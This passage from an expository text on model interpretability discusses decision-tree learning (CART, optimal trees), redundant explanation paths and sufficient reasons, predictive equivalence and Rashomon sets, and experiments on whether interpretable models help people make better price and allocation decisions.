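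### A diagonal boundary

Some simple ideas can't be expressed in any single node of an ordinary tree. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their spending. Let x be income and y be spending, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. The boundary between approval and refusal is the diagonal x = y.

An ordinary tree can compare x or y with a fixed number but can't compare them with each other, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. One way is to cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and give each strip a single threshold on y, halfway up the part of the diagonal inside that strip. Each strip ends in two leaves, so the tree has 2k leaves.

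In each strip, the tree errs on two small triangles between the diagonal and the threshold. Both short sides of a triangle have length 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). With two triangles per strip and k strips, the total error is

2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

For an error of 1%, k must be 25, and the tree has 50 leaves and 49 questions. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. A linear rule that approves whenever x − y is positive makes no errors and needs one subtraction.

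The 50-leaf tree is still quick to use. It takes at most five questions to find the right one of 25 strips and a sixth to compare y with the threshold, so a clerk could process an applicant in a minute. Every node is also plain text, such as "Is spending above 0.42?" for applicants with an income between 0.40 and 0.44. But none of the 49 nodes contains the idea that people should earn more than they spend, so a reader could check each of them and never notice it.

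The lender could fix this by adding a column for income minus spending, and then a tree with one question would be enough. But someone has to think of that column first, and anyone who already knows that the difference is what matters has less need for a tree.

### How CART grows a tree

Marton notes that greedy methods such as CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984) are still the most widely used way to learn a tree. A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. CART works as follows:

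1. Put all the training examples at the root.
2. Try every feature and every threshold, and calculate how mixed the outcomes would be in the two resulting groups.
3. Keep the question that leaves the groups least mixed.
4. Repeat the search separately in each group until a group is pure, too small to split or at the maximum depth.
5. Prune branches that don't improve predictions on examples held back from training.

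The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity. With two outcomes, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with the first outcome. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes.

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers, half of whom defaulted, and considers two questions for the root.

| Question | Defaulted and repaid among "yes" | Defaulted and repaid among "no" | Average impurity |
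|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment? | 40 and 10 | 10 and 40 | 0.320 |
| Rents a home? | 40 and 11 | 10 and 39 | 0.332 |

CART puts the missed payment at the root. The lender then discovers that one borrower, a homeowner with a missed payment, had repaid after all. Splitting on missed payments now gives groups of 39 and 11, and 10 and 40, with an average impurity of 0.332. Splitting on renting gives 40 and 11, and 9 and 40, with an average of 0.319. CART therefore puts renting at the root instead, and the rest of the tree may change too, because every later question depends on which borrowers reach it.

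Trees are notorious for this instability. It arises whenever two questions are nearly tied, which happens often in real data because several features can carry much the same information. The predictions may change far less than the tree does, which is some reassurance to the lender. It helps less with a borrower who was told last week that a missed payment came first, since that explanation may no longer match the tree.

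Greedy choice can also miss a good tree completely. In the earlier example, the lender refuses applicants when exactly one of two facts holds. If all four combinations are equally common, asking about either fact alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so neither question reduces the impurity of 0.5. If an irrelevant feature, such as the applicant's birth month, correlates slightly with past decisions by chance, CART will split on it first. With a limit of two questions per path, the tree then can't ask about both facts, so it does little better than guessing, even though a perfect tree of the same depth exists.

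Whether CART is algorithmically transparent therefore depends on which properties count. It always stops, and with a fixed rule for ties it always returns the same tree from the same data. But nobody can guarantee that this tree is close to the best one of its size. Nemecek and colleagues explain that finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so every known fast algorithm must miss the optimal tree in some cases.

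### Trees that come with a proof

Optimal learners accept the slow search in return for a guarantee. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) looks for the tree that minimises

share of errors + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. MurTree, which Demirović and colleagues published in 2022, instead minimises errors within a fixed depth and number of questions.

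The proof applies only to the stated objective. For the diagonal boundary with λ = 0.01, the best strip tree has four strips. Its error of 6.25% plus its penalty of 8% gives 14.25%, slightly less than the total for three strips or five. A lender who sets λ to 0.001 gets a larger, more accurate tree that is also provably optimal for that λ. The lender has to decide how much accuracy a smaller tree is worth, because no theorem can determine the right λ.

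There are too many possible trees to try them all. With 100 yes-or-no features, a full tree of depth 4 has 15 questions, which can be chosen in about 10³⁰ ways. Optimal learners avoid most of this work in two ways. They discard every tree containing a part that already scores worse than the best complete tree found so far. They also reuse results, because different trees often send the same group of examples to a node. For example, borrowers who missed a payment and have no guarantor form the same group whichever question came first, so the learner has to find the best subtree for them only once.

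Even then, each extra level adds a lot of computation. For a tree of depth 4, the search may have to choose a question for every group that up to three answers can define. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.3 million such groups, and at depth 5 there are about 64 million. Numerical features make this worse, because a column with 1,000 different incomes has 999 possible thresholds, each of which counts as a separate yes-or-no feature.

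Recent papers report that these limits have eased but remain. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) report in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* that optimal learners typically scale poorly to large datasets and often need numerical features to be cut into a few bands beforehand. A tree found this way is optimal only for the chosen bands. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* that the newer ConTree method searches the original thresholds directly, but that most optimal methods still work within a fixed budget of depth, leaves or features.

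The number of examples is less of an obstacle than it used to be, given enough computing power. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2022 method that handled more than 245,000 examples in under 2,000 core-hours, or up to twelve weeks on a single processor core. The method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) uses less computation by looking ahead carefully near the root and choosing greedily further down. It is much faster than GOSDT, but the resulting tree is only near-optimal.

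A tree can be proven optimal without being the only optimal tree, whereas Lipton described a unique solution for linear models. The loan rule, for example, has two optimal trees, because testing for a guarantor first gives the same three leaves and the same decisions.

Optimality doesn't prevent instability either. Suppose the lender with 100 borrowers wants the one-question tree with the fewest errors. Before the correction, the tree that asks about missed payments misclassifies 20 borrowers and the tree that asks about renting misclassifies 21. Afterwards, the numbers are 21 and 20. An optimal learner would switch questions, as CART did, and would prove each time that its tree had the fewest errors on the data it was given.

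### What small trees cost in accuracy

Small trees neither clearly won nor clearly lost in the largest recent comparison. Billa and colleagues tested ordinary decision trees, GOSDT and five other interpretable methods on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Results overlapped heavily, with no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics, such as its size or how well a straight line separates its classes, didn't reliably predict which method would do best. On another 137 datasets, where the task was to predict a number, there was a clear ranking, but trees weren't at the top. The best methods were explainable boosting machines (a modern version of Lou's additive models) and those that search for a formula.

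A practitioner who needs a yes-or-no prediction should therefore try several interpretable models instead of assuming that a tree will be less accurate. GOSDT's smaller trees did take longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". All sixteen methods in the benchmark count as interpretable, so the results don't show how much accuracy one loses by choosing them over a large ensemble or a neural network.

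Nemecek and colleagues made one such comparison on the COMPAS data. A well-tuned XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many trees, was right on more than 68% of new cases. A CART tree of depth 4 scored just under 67%, and their own tree, designed to make its least accurate leaf more accurate, scored under 65%. The CART tree's loss of one or two points seems small for a model that fits on a page. But even the best model was wrong on about 32% of cases, so the COMPAS data may contain little more information that a complex model could use.

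Better search can recover some of the lost accuracy. The 2022 method that handled 245,000 examples improved accuracy on new data by an average of 2.8% over earlier tree learners across 21 datasets. But better search can't remove errors caused by the tree's form. On the diagonal boundary, a full tree of depth 4 is limited to eight strips, so it misclassifies 1/32 of the area (3.1%) however long the search runs.

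Nemecek and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy by attaching a separate XGBoost model to every leaf of their COMPAS tree, which raised it to nearly 68%. But the attached models now make the predictions, so the printed tree is a valid explanation only when its prediction matches theirs, as it usually does. When it doesn't, a reader who traces an applicant or defendant through the tree will reach a different answer from the system's.

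### Richer questions

Oblique splits can also keep a tree small. Each one compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so a single node can test whether x − y is positive and handle the diagonal case exactly. This works well when the sum means something, as income minus spending does. But a node that adds 0.3 times age to 1.7 times the number of late payments is a small linear model, and readers have to interpret its weights before moving to the next node. Upadhya and Cohen consider oblique splits hard to interpret when they combine many features, but note that a split on only two can at least be drawn.

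Upadhya and Cohen's own proposal keeps one feature per node and replaces the threshold with a curve. An example goes left if the curve is at or below zero at the example's feature value, and right otherwise. On a toy dataset, two such nodes replaced six ordinary ones. Upadhya and Cohen also prove that the reduction in nodes can be arbitrarily large, using outcomes that alternate along a single feature.

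The proof moves the complexity from the number of nodes into the curves inside them. Suppose the right answer alternates between yes and no over ten bands of income. An ordinary tree needs nine thresholds, one for each boundary. The new tree needs only one node, but its curve has to cross zero nine times, and a reader who wants to know the rule must find all nine crossings. Upadhya and Cohen's algorithm builds each curve from a small decision tree inside the node. They could reasonably argue that a picture of one feature's effect is easier to take in than the same thresholds scattered over several levels. This is plausible, but a node count can't establish it because it leaves out everything inside the nodes.

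Park and colleagues give each node several branches instead, such as under 26, 26 to 60 and over 60. They limited the depth to 4 and compared their trees with other single trees on 21 datasets. Their trees had the best average balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies for the two classes, but also had more leaves than the others. A tree of depth 4 can have up to 16 leaves with two branches per node and up to 81 with three.

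Park and colleagues say their method suits people who want short paths more than small trees. Piltaver's results support this advice, with a reservation. Respondents compared a nine-leaf tree with three branches per node to a two-branch version, and those with a clear preference split about evenly, so extra branches alone don't seem to bother people. But extra leaves did make whole trees harder to understand, and none of Piltaver's trees had more than 11 leaves. In an 81-leaf tree, a refused applicant would still have at most four nodes to read, but a regulator could have dozens of paths to read.

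## Does the path through a tree give the reason for its prediction?

Because a small tree is easy to follow, people usually explain its prediction by reading out the path from the root to the leaf. But the path can include conditions that didn't affect the prediction. Under the loan rule, an applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor answers both questions and gets the loan, so the explanation would be "missed a payment and has a guarantor". Since the lender approves everyone who has a guarantor, listing the missed payment wrongly suggests that it contributed to the approval.

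A sufficient reason is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other facts are. Having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for this approval. The complete path is also a sufficient reason, because every input that follows it gets the prediction at its leaf. The informative sufficient reasons are the minimal ones, which become insufficient if any fact is dropped. A condition on a path is redundant if the other conditions guarantee the prediction without it.

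### Removing redundant conditions

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, give a procedure that reduces any path to a minimal sufficient reason:

1. Start with all the facts on the path.
2. Drop one fact and go through the tree again from the root. Where a question concerns a fact that is still on the list, follow the branch that agrees with it. At every other question, follow all the branches.
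3. If every leaf reached this way has the original prediction, leave the fact out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for each of the other facts.

For the applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor, we first drop the missed payment and follow both branches at the root. One leads to approval and the other leads to the guarantor question, where her answer of yes also leads to approval. The missed payment is therefore redundant. If we drop the guarantor too, we can reach the refusal leaf, so we have to keep the guarantor.

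Dropping facts from a path until a minimal reason remains takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features, which is negligible for a computer. On a small tree, a person can do it by hand. If a path contains several minimal reasons, the order in which we drop facts determines which one we find, and it may not be the shortest.

We can also find the reasons by asking which changes would reverse the prediction. A sufficient reason must include at least one fact from every such set of changes, since otherwise the prediction could change while the reason still held. A refused applicant could reverse the decision by having either a clean record or a guarantor, so any sufficient reason for her refusal must include the lack of both. An applicant with a clean record and a guarantor would lose the loan only if both facts changed, so he has two minimal reasons, each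 sufficient alone. His path contains only the clean record, because the tree approves him without testing for a guarantor. So a path can omit a sufficient reason as well as include an irrelevant fact.

### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues found redundancy in most of the trees they examined. They looked at trees from textbooks and surveys, trees that two learning programs produced from public datasets, and published trees from optimal learners. One of the programs, Interpretable AI, is a commercial tool designed to learn interpretable trees, yet with a maximum depth of 6 it produced trees with at least one redundant path on 27 of 30 datasets. The share of redundant paths ranged from none of 61 on a dataset of handwritten digits to 86% of 22 on a dataset that rates cars. On the redundant paths, the average share of unnecessary features ranged from 17% to 45%, depending on the dataset.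 For paths of up to six questions, that is typically one or two unnecessary features. On some larger datasets, a path could have more than seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

Optimal sparse trees did no better. In the published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, and up to 60% of the features on such a path were unnecessary. One of these trees uses five squares of a tic-tac-toe board to predict whether X has won. Its longest path that predicts a win has five conditions: X holds both right corners, but not the centre or either left corner. Holding the two right corners is a sufficient reason for the prediction, because the tree predicts a win for all eight combinations of the other three squares. Applying the procedure to the rest of the tree shows that six of its eight paths are redundant.

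A sufficient reason for a tree's prediction does not show that the prediction is correct. In the example, X holding both right-hand corners guarantees the tree's prediction, but X may not have won, because O may hold the square between them.

A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid redundant paths, because for some rules every tree has them. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least one of ten qualifications. Whichever qualification the tree tests first, a yes must lead to approval, and a no leaves the same problem with nine qualifications. The tree therefore has a path with nine noes followed by a yes. The last answer alone is a sufficient reason for approval, so the other nine conditions are redundant. Izza and colleagues prove this for any number of qualifications and for every tree that represents the rule exactly, including the smallest. The loan rule, which approves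 anyone who has a clean record or a guarantor, is the case with two qualifications.

Some trees have no redundant conditions. For example, if a lender refuses applicants when exactly one of two facts holds, every path in the tree needs both of its conditions. But Izza and colleagues show that only a very restricted class of functions has such trees, and they consider it very unlikely that a tree learned in practice would represent one of these functions.

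They conclude that if interpretability means giving succinct explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. They worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. This is plausible, but their evidence is about the length of paths, and they did not test whether doctors or anyone else were misled. Their conclusion also matters less in practice because their own algorithm can extract succinct explanations from a tree with very little computation. Their results do refute the common assumption that the tree already provides such explanations.

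### One rule, two trees

Redundancy also depends on which tree the lender uses. Suppose we reorder the loan tree so that it starts with "Guarantor?". A yes leads to approval, and a no leads to "Missed a payment?", where yes means refusal and no means approval. Every decision stays the same, so the two trees are predictively equivalent.

Reversing the order of the tests only moves the redundancy to a different applicant. In the new tree, the path for the applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor has one condition, which is her sufficient reason. But the path for an applicant with a clean record and no guarantor is now "no guarantor, no missed payment", and its first condition is redundant.

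The order of the questions also changes how important each feature appears. Gini importance measures how much a feature's questions reduce Gini impurity, weighted by the share of examples that reach them. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Three quarters get loans, so the impurity at the root is 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 0.375. In the original tree, the question about missed payments reduces the average impurity by 0.125, to 0.25, and the guarantor question removes the remaining 0.25. The guarantor therefore seems twice as important as the missed payment. Reversing the order swaps the two scores, though every decision stays the same.

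McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, report the same reversal for an equivalent two-feature rule. They also fitted three trees to simulated data in which the outcome was positive only if ten features were all present, and two other features were irrelevant. The three trees were predictively equivalent, but the importance of each feature varied widely among them, and some necessary features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones. Measures that depend only on a model's predictions, such as how much accuracy falls when one shuffles a feature's values, don't have this problem.

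The trees also behave differently when a fact is missing. If the clerk can't find an applicant's payment record, he can't get past the first question in the original tree, even if the applicant has a guarantor and would get the loan whatever the record showed. For that applicant, the reversed tree leads immediately to approval.

McTavish and colleagues remove these differences by converting a tree into a logical formula with no order of questions. They join the conditions on each path to approval with "and", join the paths with "or", and simplify the result with the Quine–McCluskey method. For the original loan tree, this turns "no missed payment, or a missed payment and a guarantor" into "no missed payment, or a guarantor". The reversed tree gives the same formula. Doing the same for the paths to refusal gives "missed payment and no guarantor".

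| What the lender knows | Missed payment asked first | Guarantor asked first | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a guarantor, payment record unknown | stuck | approve | approve |
| No missed payment, guarantor unknown | approve | stuck | approve |
| Missed a payment, guarantor unknown | stuck | stuck | undecided |
| No guarantor, payment record unknown | stuck | stuck | undecided |

The formula gives no prediction only when the missing fact could change the decision. McTavish and colleagues deleted each value in their test data with a probability of 50% and tried to classify the cases with trees of depth 3. Across four datasets, the formula gave a prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. Each of these predictions matched the one the tree would have given with complete data. A lender using the formula can also save money by checking the cheaper fact first and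 stopping if it determines the decision.

A minimal formula can omit some sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant is self-employed, then checks the tax return if she is and the payslip if she isn't. The minimal formula for approval has two parts, "self-employed with a good tax return" and "not self-employed with a good payslip". An applicant with both a good tax return and a good payslip would get the loan whether or not she is self-employed, so having both is a third sufficient reason. The formula omits it because the first two already cover every such applicant. McTavish and colleagues use a longer formula, the Blake canonical form, when they need the complete list.

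### Counting functions instead of trees

Predictive equivalence also affects how many good trees there appear to be for a dataset. The Rashomon set contains all models of a family that perform nearly as well as the best one on the training objective. McTavish and colleagues used the program TreeFARMS to find this set for trees with a maximum depth of 3. The objective was the share of training examples misclassified plus 0.01 for each leaf, and the set included every tree within 0.02 of the best value.

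They then counted how many different functions the trees represented, averaging the counts over five subsets of each dataset. Besides COMPAS, they used data on whether people would accept a coupon, whether wines were rated high or low, and whether breast tumours were malignant.

| Dataset | Trees in the Rashomon set | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
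| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On average, each function appears as about five trees in the wine and cancer data, six in COMPAS and twelve in the coupon data. Much of this duplication comes from trivial splits, which are easy to see. A trivial split is a final question that leads to the same prediction whatever the answer. It adds one leaf and so only 0.01 to the objective, which often keeps the tree within the limit of 0.02. Removing trees with trivial splits, which TreeFARMS can already do, accounts for 62% of the total reduction in the cancer data and more than 80% in the other three datasets. Converting the trees to formulas then removes 40% to 61% of those that remain, and these duplicates are much harder to notice.

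When researchers average over the Rashomon set, a function that many trees can represent gets extra weight. McTavish and colleagues corrected a feature-importance measure that averages this way by counting each function once. On simulated data with known importances, the correction brought the estimates for all three features 22% to 23% closer to the true values.

The table also shows that, even after the correction, 2,135 different functions fit the COMPAS data almost equally well. A path can show why the chosen tree made its prediction, but not why the lender or court should use that tree instead of one of the others.

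### A faster test for equivalence

In September 2025, two of the researchers who had studied path redundancy published a reply, *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025). It shows how to decide whether two trees are equivalent without simplifying any formulas. The algorithm compares every path in one tree with each path in the other that has a different prediction. If some input could follow both paths, the trees give different predictions for it, so they are equivalent exactly when no such input exists for any pair.

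For the two loan trees, we compare the refusal path in each with the two approval paths in the other. The original tree refuses applicants with a missed payment and no guarantor. The reversed tree approves applicants who have a guarantor, and those who have neither a guarantor nor a missed payment. No applicant can meet the conditions for both refusal and approval. Comparing the reversed tree's refusal path with the original tree's approval paths also finds no overlap, so the trees are equivalent. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the trees.

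The Quine–McCluskey method can take exponentially long because it starts by finding every minimal sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees whose features come in pairs, with one left over. For a chosen input, the prediction changes only if both features in some pair change or the leftover feature does. A minimal sufficient reason must therefore contain the leftover feature and one feature from each pair. With r pairs, there are 2ʳ such reasons, but the tree has only 6r + 3 nodes, counting leaves.

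With six pairs, a standard implementation of the older method took about 46 minutes. With seven pairs, or 45 nodes, the researchers stopped it after more than 41 hours. Their algorithm compared two trees of 6,003 nodes in under eight minutes. These trees were designed to be hard for the older method. The trees that McTavish and colleagues counted had at most eight leaves, so their method was fast enough for its purpose.

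The same construction makes it doubtful that we should look for a single reason for a prediction. In the tree with 45 nodes, one input has at least 128 minimal sufficient reasons, and the path gives no indication of most of them.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also question whether the older method is always correct. Some functions have several minimal formulas of the same size, so a program that doesn't always choose the same one could give two equivalent trees different formulas. McTavish and colleagues guard against this by sorting the input and requiring the program to be deterministic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the method is correct under these conditions but argue that determinism is hard to guarantee in practice. The main finding about Rashomon sets holds either way, because the method could only mistake equivalent trees for different ones, and any such errors would mean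 that there are even fewer distinct functions than the table shows.

### Which models make explanation easy?

If the path isn't a good enough explanation, we can still ask how hard it is to compute a better one, and whether this is easier for trees than for other models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare model families in this way in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question about predictions, they count one family as more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for models in the first family.

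The models have yes-or-no inputs and outputs and come from three families: a generalisation of decision trees in which branches may merge, linear classifiers, and networks of ReLU units. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can always answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for the hard problems.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Networks |
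|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts reverse the prediction? | easy | easy | hard |
| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | easy | easy | hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | hard | easy | harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts lead to approval? | easy | hard | hard |

Trees do better than networks on all four questions, which supports the usual ranking. Linear models do better than networks on three of them, but neither trees nor linear models are better than the other overall.

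The shortest reason is easy to find for a linear model because the facts' contributions add up. Suppose an applicant's score is 2.5 points above the threshold, and reversing her four facts would lower the score by 5, 3, 1 and 1 points. The facts we leave out of the reason might all be reversed at once, so their combined effect can't exceed 2.5 points. We can leave out the two 1-point facts, and the other two form the shortest reason. In a tree, one fact's contribution depends on the others, so we can't rank the facts by fixed contributions. The procedure from Izza and colleagues quickly finds a reason from which no fact can be dropped, but finding the shortest reason is NP-hard.

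Counting the inputs that a model approves is easier for a tree than for a linear model. With ten yes-or-no facts, a leaf that comes after three different questions receives 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 possible inputs, so we only have to add up these numbers for the approval leaves. For a linear model, we would have to count the combinations of weights whose sum reaches the threshold, and no fast exact method is known.

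Later work has extended these comparisons. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies how many facts could change without affecting the prediction, as when a lender tells someone that she would have been refused even if her income had been higher. This is again easier to compute for trees and linear models than for networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines the same three families but considers only realistic inputs. A sufficient reason normally has to hold even for impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so it may include conditions that only rule out such people and are redundant in practice.

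These results describe how a computer's work grows in the worst case as models get larger. We can learn less about human understanding from them than the word "interpretable" suggests, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. Finding the shortest reason on a path with four conditions means checking at most 15 combinations, which takes a computer almost no time, even though the general problem is NP-hard. The results also compare whole families of models, whereas Lipton argued that what matters is the size of the particular model. All four questions are trivial for the loan rule in any of its three forms.

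Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several model families besides trees for which an algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time, including naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models. Being able to compute reasons efficiently does not guarantee that a model is easy to understand, since few people would call a nearest-neighbour model with a million stored examples easy to understand.

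### In defence of the path

A defender of trees can reply that everything in a redundant path is true. The applicant missed a payment and has a guarantor, and everyone for whom both are true gets the loan. The path also accurately records how the tree reached its decision. Anyone can check it by answering the questions again, without a second program to pick out the important facts.

A sufficient reason doesn't provide such a record. For an applicant with a clean record and a guarantor, "has a guarantor" is a minimal sufficient reason, but the original loan tree didn't check for a guarantor on that applicant's path. Izza and colleagues recognise this difficulty in their tic-tac-toe example, where they set aside a valid reason because it includes squares the tree did not check on the path and so gives little insight into that path. Their procedure uses only facts from the path, which keeps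 the explanation close to the computation but can miss other good reasons.

So the defence succeeds for anyone checking the computation. An auditor who suspects that a clerk entered a wrong answer needs the complete path, including any redundant conditions, because a wrong answer to any question on it could have sent the applicant to a different part of the tree. Lipton's criteria require no more than this, since a tree with redundant conditions in its paths can still be simulatable and decomposable.

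The defence is much weaker for someone who wants to know what the decision depended on. Suppose another lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment or has no income, and its tree tests for missed payments first. An applicant who has never missed a payment but has no income would receive the explanation "no missed payment and no income". Both conditions are true, but the explanation suggests that her good payment record counted against her. Changing a redundant condition alone can never reverse a decision, because the remaining conditions still guarantee it, so an applicant who tries to change every condition on the path could waste a lot of effort.

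Some readers will notice the redundancy themselves. Piltaver's respondents, who could see the whole tree, could usually say what would have to change for it to classify an animal differently. A refused applicant usually sees only her own path, and nobody can tell from that path alone which conditions are redundant, because that depends on the other branches.

A lender could give both kinds of explanation by printing the complete path and marking the conditions that form a minimal sufficient reason. This would take almost no extra work. The applicant would then know which facts were enough to decide her case, and an auditor could still retrace every step.

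## Does a model that meets the criteria help people use it well?

People want to understand a model for different reasons. A loan officer wants to use it to make better decisions, an auditor wants to find its faults before it does harm, and a refused applicant wants to know whether she has grounds to object. Researchers have mostly studied tasks like the loan officer's, where using a model well means following its output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Someone who can simulate the model won't necessarily do either.

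### The same prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan tested this in four preregistered experiments. Their 3,800 participants, all recruited on Mechanical Turk, estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

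The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two versions agreed. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, but some participants also saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

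In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A separate group worked without a model.

On ordinary apartments, people who had the model made smaller errors than people who didn't, though they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to a visible two-feature model than to a hidden eight-feature one. They found no significant difference (p = 0.5), even though people with the visible model could simulate it far better. Those people also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates didn't reflect it. The difference in confidence wasn't significant when the researchers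 repeated the experiment.

Seeing a model's weights seems to affect how much people rely on it. The planned comparison can miss this because it changes the number of features and the visibility of the weights together, so their effects can cancel out. The paper's appendix tests them separately. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights deviated more from the model's predicted prices for ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). In the third, seeing the weights changed how much people followed the model's advice (p = 0.001), apparently making them follow it more. The researchers hadn't preregistered either test, but the two results suggest that the effect of visible weights depends on the surrounding procedure.

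### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The last two apartments in each test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

$700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000

but the apartment had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for an apartment of the same size with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 to have three bathrooms and one bedroom.

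The weight of $350,000 makes some sense as a description of the data. Apartments with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too, and they are probably better in other ways that the formula omits, so the weight on bathrooms picks up some of that value. It fails for an apartment that has many bathrooms without the bedrooms and other advantages that usually come with them. The same dependence on omitted features reversed the sign of the vaccination weight.

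People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw no weights (p = 0.003), although the figure might have alerted them to the problem. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but those who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price. People with no model did better on this apartment than any group that had one.

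The researchers then repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere, and got much the same results. In both experiments, the group that saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model. On ordinary apartments, its price estimates were also the furthest from the model's and from the actual prices. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it is a reason not to assume that showing people more of a model is always better.

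### Estimating first and flagging unusual cases

The third experiment changed the order of events. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then saw its prediction for each apartment, next to their own first estimate, and could revise. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

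Someone who starts at $700,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and ends at $900,000 has moved two thirds of the way, so the weight is 0.67. A weight of 1 means accepting the prediction and 0 means ignoring it. The weight again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not matter whether the researchers described the hidden model's predictions as coming from a model or from a human expert.

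This time, however, people who saw the weights corrected the model's prices for the odd apartments about as well as everyone else. The researchers suggest two reasons why they had done worse before. A screen full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself (information overload). People also tend to stay near a number they have just considered (anchoring), and in the first two experiments that number was their guess at the model's output. People who saw the weights correctly guessed that the output would be high. The others guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and starting from that lower number may have helped them estimate the price.

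The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, which also removed this source of anchoring. It used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and were asked to take this into account.

| Experiment | People compared | Correction of the three-bathroom price by people who saw the weights |
|---|---|---|
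| 1: New York prices | 998 | less than others (p = 0.003) |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 598 | less than others (p < 0.001) |
| 3: own estimates first | 802 | no significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4: no warning | 397 | less than others (p < 0.001) |
| 4: with warning | 403 | no significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The warning increased corrections overall and removed the difference between the groups for this apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a difference remained but was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

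These results show that the effect can occur without anchoring on a guess. They are consistent with the overload explanation but don't establish it. Seeing the sum may instead have made the price look justified, since three bathrooms at $350,000 each account for most of it, and a warning would weaken that impression too. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed the layout.

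### Staff who use models at work

Mechanical Turk workers who earn $1.00 to $2.50 for a short task may not behave like professionals, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan acknowledge that results could differ with experts, other tasks or other models. Their participants also didn't learn the true prices during the test, whereas professionals often find out how their decisions turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that outcome feedback affected trust more strongly and reliably than interpretability did, but that both had only modest effects on performance.

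Employees do not clearly do better than the Mechanical Turk workers. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's article for MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. The allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales for half of their decisions, and from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales, promotions and holidays for the other half.

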